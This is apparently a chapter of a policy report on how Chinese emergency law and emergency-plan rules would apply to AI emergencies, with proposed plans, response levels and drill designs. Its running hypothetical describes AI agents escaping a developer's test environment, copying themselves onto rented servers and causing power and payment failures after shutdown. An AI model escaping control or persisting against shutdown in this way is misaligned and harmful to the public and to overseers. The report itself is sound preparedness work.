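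The third condition is the most demanding, and its wording doesn't settle whether officials must first try the ordinary measures and fail, or need only show that the measures would fail. The article requires only that the measures "cannot" control the harm, which allows officials to judge this in advance. That is the better reading for fast-moving events, but a cautious official could insist on trying everything first.

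Legislators could have settled this after COVID-19 but didn't. Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that the article's wording stayed the same from December 2021 until the final vote in June 2024.

Under the article's second paragraph, extraordinary measures (非常措施) taken after a declaration must either follow "relevant laws" or be laid down separately by the NPC Standing Committee. The paragraph gives the State Council no equivalent power to write new measures. If the State Council declared a state of emergency in three cities, it would still need a statute or a decision by the legislature to do anything there that ordinary law forbids.

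### Who decides, and for which area

The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) divides the decision by area.

| Area | Who decides | Who proclaims |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country or particular provinces | NPC Standing Committee (Article 67) | The president (Article 80) |
| Parts of provinces | State Council, "in accordance with the provisions of law" (Article 89) | Not specified |

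Autonomous regions such as Inner Mongolia and centrally administered cities such as Shanghai count as provinces here. Under Article 80 of the constitution, the president acts on decisions of the NPC and its Standing Committee, so the article doesn't clearly cover a State Council decision. The premier would be the obvious person to announce such a decision, because under the 1996 Martial Law statute the premier announces martial law when the State Council imposes it in part of a province.

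Until 2004 the constitution referred to martial law in all three articles. That year's amendment replaced "martial law" with "state of emergency" and added the phrase "in accordance with the provisions of law" only to the article on the State Council's power. CECC's *2004 Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2004) prints the old and new wording side by side.

In Xinhua's *Constitutional amendment paves way for Emergency Law* (2004), law professor Li Shuguang traced the change to SARS. He explained that martial law was for severe turmoil, while emergency law would also cover natural disasters, public health and economic crises. His colleague Cai Dingjian added that martial law usually involves military measures, whereas a state of emergency normally needs only administrative ones.

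The Martial Law statute remains in force despite the amendment. It applies to unrest, riots and serious disturbances that endanger the state or public security, and it allows controls on the press, post and telecommunications. Some of those controls might slow escaped AI agents, but a technical failure on its own doesn't meet the statute's conditions. Martial law would become relevant only if the failure led to serious unrest, such as riots during a long power cut, and even then its purpose would be to restore order in the streets.

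### A law that China started to write

The Martial Law statute sets out procedures and measures for unrest. China has no equivalent statute for other states of emergency, although it planned one. When the constitution changed, an Emergency Law was already among the 76 laws on the legislature's five-year plan. The State Council drafted a State of Emergency Law for the most extreme cases, but after several revisions the legislature renamed it the Emergency Response Law and adopted it in 2007 as a statute for ordinary emergencies.

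COVID-19 revived the idea of a separate State of Emergency Law. In Caixin's *China Mulls Post-Pandemic Changes to Decade-Old Emergency Response Law* (2020), Yu An of Tsinghua University argued that only such a law could resolve the existing law's problems, because both the government's emergency powers and citizens' rights needed a basis in high-level legislation. Lin Hongchao of the China University of Political Science and Law wanted a law that would classify states of emergency and lower the threshold for declaring one. The Emergency Response Law would then cover "normal" emergencies and the new law "abnormal" ones.

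A spokesman for a legal commission linked to the NPC replied to a similar proposal in May 2020, saying that the Emergency Response Law already had many of the same functions and that the relevant agencies would study whether a separate law was necessary. He gave no date for the study. Yang finds that reform of the health emergency system then slowed under zero-COVID, and that the main legislative rewrites sped up only after China relaxed its controls in January 2023. Those rewrites, including the public health emergency law that Xinhua reported in September 2025, dealt with ordinary emergency response.

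Vietnam, which also has a ruling communist party and a standing committee that acts for its legislature, took the other course and adopted a law on the state of emergency. Báo Chính phủ's *Law on the State of Emergency adopted* (2025), from the Vietnamese government's news service, reports that the law distinguishes disaster, security and defence emergencies and covers the measures officials may use in them. The law's definition includes the serious threat of a disaster as well as a disaster itself. A Chinese law with that definition could at least apply when someone was about to release an engineered pathogen.

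### Why China didn't declare one for COVID-19

Wuhan stopped public transport on 23 January 2020 and later closed off residential blocks, confining some 11 million people. China did not declare a constitutional state of emergency, although the outbreak was the obvious case for one. Lex-Atlas, an academic survey of legal responses to COVID-19, calls this particularly strange because the 2004 amendment was a response to an epidemic.

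One of several explanations scholars have offered is that ordinary law already gave the state broad powers. The China Story, an Australian academic site, argues that the infectious disease and emergency laws deliberately leave local governments room to use their powers flexibly. Changhao Wei, who runs NPC Observer, told the South China Morning Post that the state had broad legal authority over public health emergencies and could quickly fill any gaps, as it did by amending the criminal code in 2020. If ordinary powers are that broad, Article 103's third condition is almost impossible to meet.

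Pils gives a more political explanation. She argues that the government didn't "need" its formal emergency powers because it could rely on its everyday coercive apparatus and its experience of running campaigns. Lex-Atlas also points to the lack of detailed procedures for declaring an emergency. These explanations are compatible, but all are inferred from how the government behaved, not drawn from an official account of the decision.

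Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether the restrictions were lawful without a declaration. The dispute centred on Article 50 of the public security law then in force, which let police fine or detain people who disobeyed government orders issued in a "state of emergency". Tong Zhiwei, a law professor, argued in an open letter that the phrase meant a state of emergency declared under the constitution, so police couldn't use the article against people who broke COVID-19 rules. Censors removed the letter. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s harsh zero-Covid measures risk eroding trust in the rule of law*, he also argued that Shanghai officials lacked the authority to justify the harshest measures by citing an emergency. Chinascope summarises an article that made the same argument after its author consulted more than 20 professors. The article objected to officials forcibly moving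 residents to quarantine centres and making them hand over their house keys.

Other scholars read Article 50 broadly, arguing that its drafters wrote it to enforce the planned State of Emergency Law and that it should therefore apply to the emergencies covered by that law's successor. Police had long taken this view. According to NPC Observer, a study of almost 1,900 police decisions from 2013 to early 2020 found that police had treated smog, typhoon warnings and bans on outdoor fires as "states of emergency". In one Sichuan case, a woman spent 10 days in detention for burning mulberry branches at the edge of a forest, and the courts upheld the penalty.

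NPC Observer finds the narrow reading better supported, because the legislature wrote Article 50 soon after the 2004 amendment and an official commentary linked the two. The police and the courts agreed, which gave the police a practical advantage, but the legal objection is still strong.

From February 2020, many local officials also declared a "wartime state", a status they had invented. In a Japanese study of these declarations, Liu (2021) describes it as essentially a form of crisis management. The central government in effect banned the practice from January 2021. An AI emergency could also tempt local leaders to declare "war" on a runaway system, which would sound decisive but add nothing to their legal powers.

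### The National Security Law's crisis provisions

Articles 62 to 68 of the 2015 National Security Law offer another route. Under Article 63, when a major event endangers national security, central departments and local authorities start their emergency plans and take control measures under the direction of the central leading body for national security. In practice, that body is the Party's Central National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

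This route doesn't require a vote by the legislature or a public declaration. It would suit an AI event in which officials suspected a foreign attack on the power grid, or one that involved the CAC, the police and the military. The commission could decide which of them would lead. But Article 63 requires the measures to follow the law, so this route mainly changes who directs the response. It doesn't let officials search computers or restrict payments in ways that other laws forbid.

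If an especially major event requires a state of emergency, Article 64 refers the decision back to the constitutional procedure. Article 65 then allows special measures that restrict people's rights or add to their duties, according to law or NPC Standing Committee rules. Officials would therefore lack the same statute as under Article 103.

Using the national security route too early would also cause problems. The state security minister has described AI mainly as a weapon of hostile forces, and officials working from that view might look for an enemy when the cause was a badly supervised test in Hangzhou. They could also be slower to share technical details with foreign laboratories that might help. The route makes most sense when there is evidence of an attack, or when ministries can't agree and the damage is spreading.

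### The escaped agents when power and payments fail

Suppose the escaped agents reach systems that run electricity networks and process payments. The table continues the earlier count of hours since the escape.

| Hour | What happens | Condition in Article 103 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Power fails in several cities, and hospitals switch to generators | A major threat to life exists |
| 36 | More than 10 million people in three provinces have no power, and shops in five provinces can't take electronic payments | The event is probably especially major |
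| 44 | Officials have shut down the developer's machines, but copies on rented servers cause new power cuts | Ordinary measures may be inadequate |
| 52 | Regional network restrictions, approved by the State Council, haven't stopped the power cuts | Officials have strong evidence that ordinary measures can't control the harm |

The grade at hour 36 is based on the threshold for power cuts in the CAC's 2023 draft guide. By then the event clearly meets the first two conditions. Meeting the third takes another 16 hours if officials try each ordinary measure in turn. If the number of affected systems kept doubling every six hours, it would grow more than sixfold in that time. This is a good reason to let officials rely on a technical forecast that the remaining measures will fail.

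The fourth condition depends on what a declaration would add to existing powers. Without one, officials could close data centres, requisition equipment and restrict movement. The State Council could probably also organise cash deliveries and ration fuel for generators under Article 75, which lets it act when an event seriously disrupts the economy.

Declaring a state of emergency could help with measures that conflict with people's ordinary rights. Copies of the agents might be running on millions of private computers, but Article 83 requires governments to protect the freedom and secrecy of communications when they collect information. The NPC Standing Committee could authorise technical teams to scan private machines and network traffic for a limited time. It could also cap withdrawals and postpone debt payments while the banks restored their records. Officials would have firmer grounds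 for punishing people who disobeyed, because nobody could dispute that a constitutional state of emergency existed.

None of this would find a hidden copy or restart a power station. Legal permission to inspect more traffic would achieve little if engineers could not tell the agents' traffic from ordinary traffic.

### Whether the decision could come in time

The State Council could act first. The premier convenes its meetings, and a decision might take only a few hours. At the same doubling rate, the number of affected systems would grow by about 60% in four hours. The constitution refers to parts of provinces in the plural, so one decision could cover affected cities in all three provinces that have lost power.

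That option becomes doubtful if whole provinces lose power. Declaring a state of emergency separately in every city of a province would have the same effect as declaring one for the whole province, which only the NPC Standing Committee may do. It is also unclear which law the State Council would be acting "in accordance with", because China has no statute on states of emergency.

The NPC Standing Committee usually meets every two months, but its chairperson can call an extra session at short notice. More than half the members must attend. Gathering them during a power cut might take a day, and the number of affected systems could grow sixteenfold in that time. The committee would then have to approve the extraordinary measures as well as the declaration, and a hurried text could easily cover the wrong systems or stay in force too long.

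China's leaders can reach a political decision much faster than this. According to Echowall, a European site about China, the decision to close Wuhan must have gone through the Party's central leadership, and residents had only a few hours' notice. In an AI emergency, the Party's leaders would probably also decide first, and state bodies would then give the decision legal form.

Ordinary measures could continue while the NPC Standing Committee assembled. Guizhou, for example, could keep its servers disconnected. A slow declaration would therefore do serious harm only if responders urgently needed a power they didn't have. The committee's legal staff could reduce that risk by drafting a decision in advance that left the area and end date blank and included a short list of measures specific to software.

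### Relying on ordinary powers

Ordinary powers are quicker to use and easier to adjust than constitutional emergency powers. A city can disconnect one data centre in the morning and reconnect it in the evening without a national announcement. If payments have already failed, announcing the first state of emergency in the country's history could make people rush to the banks to withdraw the remaining cash. Officials also have experience with ordinary powers but not with the constitutional ones, which have never been used.

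Ordinary response has some limits too, such as proportionality and the duty to file emergency decisions with a people's congress standing committee. Gan (2024), in *How the Rule of Law is Still Possible*, treats later approval by the people and their representatives as one of the main restraints on emergency power. The filing duty is a weak version of this restraint because Article 25 doesn't require the committee to approve the decisions.

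The argument against stretching ordinary powers is that officials can end up with extraordinary powers that no one decided to give them. During COVID-19, officials confined millions of people whose constitutional rights formally remained in force, and courts gave those people little help. In an AI emergency, officials might begin a "temporary" inspection of all network traffic after one AI system escapes, and never end it. Declaring a state of emergency would at least require a national body to name the area covered and put its decision on record.

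The NPC Standing Committee's approval is a limited check, because the committee would be unlikely to refuse a request that the leadership had already approved. Pils argues that no Chinese institution is independent enough of the Party to enforce legal limits on power. The constitution also sets no maximum length for a state of emergency.

Even at level one, officials should use ordinary powers to disconnect machines, restore electricity and protect hospitals. They should seek a declaration when they want to do something ordinary law doesn't allow, such as searching private computers across a province. The request should identify that measure and explain why narrower ones would fail. The decision should set a date for the power to end unless the NPC Standing Committee votes to extend it.

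## Writing an AI emergency plan and placing it among existing plans

Without a plan for AI emergencies, officials facing the escaped agents would have to improvise on questions such as when a national response starts and who calls the data centre in Guizhou. A special or departmental plan could have settled these questions months earlier. China's rules on writing such plans show who could produce one for AI and how much authority it would have.

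### Who writes, approves and rehearses each plan

Under Articles 26 to 28 of the Emergency Response Law, the State Council organises the writing of national special plans, and local governments adapt higher-level plans to local conditions. Emergency management departments check that the plans fit together. Drafters must consult widely, and they must revise a plan when circumstances change or a drill exposes a problem.

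The State Council's General Office set out the procedure in January 2024, in *突发事件应急预案管理办法*, its measures on managing emergency plans.

| Plan | Drafted by | Approved by | Filed with | Minimum rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Plan | Ministry of Emergency Management | Party's Central Committee and State Council | No filing rule | No fixed interval |
| National special plan | Lead department for that kind of event | State Council, after the Ministry of Emergency Management checks that it fits other plans | No filing rule | Every three years |
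| National departmental plan | The department | The department's own meeting | State Council | Every three years |
| Local overall plan | Local emergency management department | Local Party committee and government | Government one level up | No fixed interval |
| Local special plan | Local lead department | Local government | Lead department one level up | Every three years |
| Company plan | The company | The head of the company | Emergency and industry authorities, for central state-owned groups | Drills for listed industries, at no fixed interval |

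The measures do not require a private company to file its plan with the government, so officials might never read an AI developer's plan. The company must show the plan to its staff and to other organisations and areas that an emergency might affect. For a chemical plant, these are its neighbours, but a developer whose AI agents could enter any network in the country would struggle to identify them all.

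Local governments and their departments should normally evaluate their plans every three years. Whoever wrote a plan must revise it promptly if the risks, the law or the command arrangements change significantly. Article 37 of the measures also lets companies, private organisations and citizens propose revisions, so an AI laboratory could formally suggest adding AI to an existing plan.

Governments normally publish their emergency plans within 20 working days of issuing them, so an AI agent with internet access could read how officials intended to stop it. The measures allow a shortened public version when parts of a plan must stay secret. They also allow departments to write a separate working handbook (应急工作手册) with procedures, equipment and telephone numbers. The handbook is the natural place for shutdown instructions, which might change every time a developer updates its software.

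Two less common kinds of plan could also help. "Adjacent or related" local governments may write a joint plan for regional events. The word "related" would let Zhejiang, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia prepare together even though they share no border. National departments and very large cities may write catastrophe plans (巨灾应急预案). According to *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读*, an interview with an emergency management official, these plans are for the same extreme events that call for decisive escalation under the National Plan.

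### No public AI plan by late October 2026

No Chinese authority appears to have announced an emergency plan for AI by late October 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* up to 29 October mention new export controls, talks with the United States and experts' draft AI laws, but no such plan. Headlines are weak evidence, and a confidential plan could exist, but it would be of little use in the first hour of an emergency to developers and data centres that had never heard of it.

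AI developers have no general duty to write an emergency plan. Article 36 of the Emergency Response Law requires specific emergency plans from mines, metal smelters, construction companies, and businesses that make, sell, transport, store or use dangerous goods. Article 37 extends the requirement to public transport and crowded places. Neither article mentions AI developers, and model weights don't fit well under "dangerous goods", whose listed examples are explosives, chemicals and radioactive material. Article 35 requires every organisation to look for hazards, but not to write a plan.

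Other rules require part of an AI emergency plan. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prepare plans for cybersecurity incidents, and a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, calls for generative AI providers to plan for security emergencies. A developer could satisfy both with a plan that covers leaked customer data and a chatbot that produces banned content, but doesn't cover escaped AI agents or a dangerous test result.

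### Four places for an AI plan

The comparison below covers how quickly the plan could be adopted under each placement, how far it would bind other ministries, whether it would cover biological and physical harm, and how much technical detail it could include.

| Placement | Speed | Authority over other ministries | Biological and physical harm | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex to the national cybersecurity incident plan | Medium | Limited to the existing plan's arrangements | Weak | Good for networks |
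| New national special plan | Slow | Strongest | Best | Moderate, with a handbook for the rest |
| CAC departmental plan | Fastest | Weak, unless other ministries sign it | Weak | Good |
| Compulsory developer plans | Medium | None | Good for the model, poor for the public response | Best |

China could add an AI annex to its national plan for cybersecurity incidents, which has existed since 2017. The people who would stop an escaped agent already work with that plan, and they would have one fewer plan to choose from during an emergency than if AI had its own. But a useful annex would change the plan's command arrangements, response procedures, main measures and grading standards, and a revision that changes any of these normally has to go through drafting, approval and filing again. The annex would also treat AI as a network problem, which suits escaped agents but would leave the wrong specialists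 handling an emergency in which AI had helped someone with a pathogen.

The CAC could adopt a departmental plan at its own meeting. It could also issue the plan jointly with the health commission and the police, and the State Council's General Office could forward it to the rest of the government. Issuing it jointly would make the plan much more useful, but persuading each additional agency to sign would take time.

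A special plan would have the most authority because the State Council approves it and the National Plan leaves each department's specific duties in a national command body to these plans. It could therefore specify what the health commission must do when the CAC reports a dangerous model. An administrative regulation would still be needed to put the CAC's authority over provinces beyond doubt, but a special plan could name a standing command body in advance. You Zhibin, in *中国应急预案体系的建设方向探讨* (2024), argues that China should build its plans and its national command system together, and that the plans can only work with stronger unified command.

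The drawback is time, because the lead department would have to consult in writing every ministry whose duties the plan affected before the Ministry of Emergency Management and the State Council considered it. Revising the planning measures themselves took from 2021 to January 2024. High-level interest can shorten the process. Gansu province's 2025 rules on managing plans let a government order a special plan outside the normal drafting schedule, and nothing suggests that it would be harder for the State Council to do the same.

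Developers' plans would include instructions that no ministry can write, such as how to cancel an agent's passwords without destroying the logs. China could require these plans through a mandatory standard on agent safety, which Outlook India reports is already being drafted. But developers can't tell a hospital what to do, and a standard limited to agents might not cover a model that answers questions about pathogens.

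The best course is to work towards a special plan but act before it is ready. The CAC, the health commission and the police could first issue a joint departmental plan while the standard-setters write the requirements for developers. The special plan could then adopt the parts that worked. An annex is the weakest option because it would take much of the effort of a special plan but leave out the event for which China is least prepared.

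### Commitments before the danger appears

Zhang and colleagues propose a developer plan called a frontier safety policy. The developer lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to the safeguards it will apply if a model crosses one. It also commits to regular tests and to planning for emergencies. For example, a developer might promise not to publish the weights of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen.

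The proposal covers the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law. Setting thresholds and preparing safeguards belong to prevention and preparedness, and repeated testing belongs to monitoring and warning. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

Zhang and colleagues would build the requirement into the existing approval process for public generative AI services. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a provider has to keep documents on its training data and its monitoring, and its model has to pass an assessment covering 31 risks. They would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and add tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment. The policy should include several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the safeguards exist before they are needed. A February 2024 draft of the requirements already included an instruction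 for providers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

The main reason for deciding beforehand is that people decide badly during a crisis. A company that has just spent heavily on a model will find arguments for releasing it, but if it set a threshold a year earlier, it has to explain why it is breaking its word. Officials and developers also don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept a costly safeguard that applies only if the capability appears. If an emergency happens anyway, the test records will help investigators establish when the capability emerged.

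AI companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary safety promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Zhang and colleagues report that these three and five other signatories have not done so. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test models before release, but only three of the 13 Chinese developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published results of risk evaluations. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose policy had been the first of its kind, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This record supports making the policies compulsory. It also suggests that an official should check them, since a company that ignores a public promise may also fill in a mandatory form carelessly.

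Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies work only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure, and depend on good tests and sensible thresholds. Their use of the approval process leaves another gap, because approval comes just before a model reaches the public. The agents in the escaped-agents event leave a test environment, perhaps months before the developer applies for approval. The duty should therefore apply to developers as soon as they train or test advanced models. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the threshold has to apply before publication.

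### A skeleton special plan

National special plans concentrate on command, grading, warning, response levels, reporting and support. The skeleton below is illustrative and follows that pattern.

> 1. **Scope.** This plan covers AI systems that act outside human direction and whose actions their operators can't promptly stop or reverse. It also covers models that give substantial help towards mass harm. Other accidents involving AI stay under the plan for that kind of accident.
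> 2. **Lead body.** A standing AI emergency command is staffed at all hours. The CAC directs the response to loss of control. For a biological capability, the National Health Commission makes the final decision and the CAC deals with the model. If the two disagree about which case applies, the CAC leads until the head of the command decides, within one hour.
> 3. **Grading.** Incidents with the same cause receive one grade, based on their combined harm. Until investigators establish the cause, similar technical traces are enough to grade incidents together.
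> 4. **Local action.** Any local government may disconnect affected machines in its area without permission. It must preserve the evidence and tell the command immediately. Nobody may reconnect the machines until the command agrees.
> 5. **Contacts.** A confidential handbook lists two people at each major developer who can order a shutdown, the duty desks of large data centres, two laboratories that can repeat a biological test, suppliers of genetic material, and the foreign ministry's contacts for laboratories abroad. The command tests every number monthly, sometimes at night.
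> 6. **Drills.** The command holds one discussion exercise and one unannounced shutdown test each year. An outside body evaluates both, and the command revises the plan within three months.

The plan would also need triggers for each national response level. These use observable facts, so nobody has to wait for loss figures.

| Response level | Escaped agents | Dangerous biological capability in a public model |
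|---|---|---|
| Four | Agents have entered one outside organisation | The developer or a competent laboratory reports the capability |
| Three | Organisations in two provinces find similar traces | A second laboratory confirms the result |
| Two | Copies keep running after the first shutdown, or reach a hospital or utility | Somebody appears to be trying to use the model |
| One | Power, payments or medical care are failing in several provinces | People are ill, or a release appears imminent |

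When officials can't tell which of two levels applies, they should start at the higher one and lower it later. Level four commits the government to little more than a duty team and some telephone calls, so a false alarm at that level would use few resources.

The first hour depends on what has gone wrong.

| Minutes | Escaped agents | Dangerous biological capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The duty officer confirms the report by calling a number in the handbook | The duty officer does the same and brings in the health commission |
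| 10–30 | The developer cancels the agents' credentials and names every machine they have used; data centres isolate those machines but leave them switched on | The developer preserves the test records; Chinese platforms pause new downloads |
| 30–45 | The national computer emergency response team sends technical traces to every province | A second laboratory receives the model and the test |
| 45–60 | The command warns hospitals that rely on any service it may shut down, then decides on wider measures | The health commission asks suppliers of genetic material to check recent and new orders |

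If nobody knows whose agents they are, the emergency response team acts first, since comparing traces is the quickest way to find the developer. The team could plausibly serve as the command's technical arm. In May 2026 it announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of several government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).

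### Turning the pathogen-help event into an exercise

GB/T 46791-2025, *应急预案情景构建方法*, is a recommended national standard on using scenarios to write and improve emergency plans. It has been in effect since 1 July 2026 and is meant mainly for governments. Drafters choose a scenario, list the tasks it creates, compare the abilities those tasks need with the abilities they have, and then revise the plan.

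One of the standard's methods for choosing a scenario is a matrix that combines likelihood with severity. It rates a very unlikely event of the highest severity as a "general" risk, the same level as a highly likely event with trivial consequences. A ministry that relied on the matrix might rehearse for minor software faults and never for the pathogen. The standard also allows experts to choose scenarios by studying past events and trends, which is the better method here.

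Drafters next fill in a one-page summary. Most of its headings come from physical disasters.

| Heading | Entry for the pathogen-help event |
|---|---|
| Description | Tuesday, 09:00: a test finds that a model, public for four months, gives substantial help with a pathogen |
| Casualties | None on the first day; experts estimate a range in case somebody uses the model |
| Damage, evacuation and contamination | None |
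| Economic loss | Businesses lose a service if officials take the model offline |
| Secondary events | An attempted misuse; panic buying of medicine |
| Public opinion | A journalist learns the model's name |
| Recovery period | No natural end, because copies remain in circulation |
| Comparable events | Lost radioactive material |

Under the standard, the plan should specify each task's lead department, supporting departments, procedure, and the resources needed and available. One task here is to alert suppliers of genetic material. The health commission would lead, with help from the CAC and the police, and it would need a current list of suppliers. If nobody has one, the drafters can discover this serious gap before the exercise begins.

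The players should include a district government, the CAC, the health commission, the police, a developer and a supplier. They receive the following messages one at a time.

| Time | Message | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The developer telephones its district government, which has no AI specialist | Whether the CAC and the health commission hear within an hour |
| 10:00 | A district leader asks everyone to wait for a second test | Whether anybody reports anyway |
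| 11:30 | The second laboratory needs until the next day | Which cheap precautions start without confirmation |
| 14:00 | A supplier reports an odd order from an unknown buyer | Whether the police join smoothly and one body still decides |
| 16:00 | A journalist asks about the model by name | Who answers, and what they leave out |
| 09:00 next day | The laboratory confirms the result, but the buyer proves to be a university | Whether officials can drop one alarm and keep the other |

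The request to wait matters most, because an exercise in which every local leader behaves perfectly would miss the failure that occurred in Wuhan a few months after Hubei's own outbreak exercises. The false lead is included because players who find a terrorist in every drill will learn to suspect one behind every order.

Observers should record how long steps take, such as pausing downloads and reaching the first supplier. The standard also includes checking whether a task has a backup if communications or other services fail. The organisers could test this by making the developer's main contact unreachable from noon. Afterwards, each gap goes into a table with a responsible department and a deadline.

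### Copied plans and staged drills

A sceptic could fairly say that China already has many emergency plans that officials copied from a higher level and never used, and that an AI plan would be one more. The government largely accepts this criticism of existing plans. The introduction to the 2025 standard describes poor quality and impracticality as common problems in emergency plans. The emergency management official interviewed about the 2024 measures spoke of plans that were hard to carry out and drills that were not realistic enough.

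Copying also appears in the rules on plans. Gansu's six points for reviewing a plan repeat the national list almost word for word. This is fairly harmless in a regulation, which is supposed to follow the one above it, but much worse in a plan, because a county that copies "notify the relevant departments" hasn't decided whom to call.

Under the National Plan, officials can be held responsible if they fail to write or revise a plan or to hold regular drills, but they can avoid both charges with a copied plan and a scripted drill. Ordering every county to write an AI plan would therefore produce many copied plans, mostly in places with no AI developer or large data centre. Only the national government, the provinces with major developers or data centres, and the companies themselves need a full plan. Elsewhere, counties need only a page that lists what to look for and which number to call.

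Some local authorities are trying to make plans more practical. Chaoyang, a Beijing district, said in a note on its 2025 draft rules that it wanted plans built around scenarios and written as instructions. Jiang, Zhang and Hu argue in *突发事件应急预案的若干理论与实践问题思辨* (2024) that a plan's effectiveness depends on every stage from drafting to revision, and that officials should manage it as a continuing process. On that view, the document matters less than thephone calls, arguments and corrections needed to keep it current.

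An AI plan is easier to test realistically than a flood plan in one respect: the command can't cause a flood, but it can ask a data centre without warning to isolate 50 test machines, and time the response. A copied plan would fail that test within minutes because its names and numbers would belong to someone else. Tests should also happen far more often than the three-year minimum. TC260 has had to rewrite its description of AI risks every year since 2024, so a plan written for the first version and rehearsed three years later would have prepared officials for the wrong agents.
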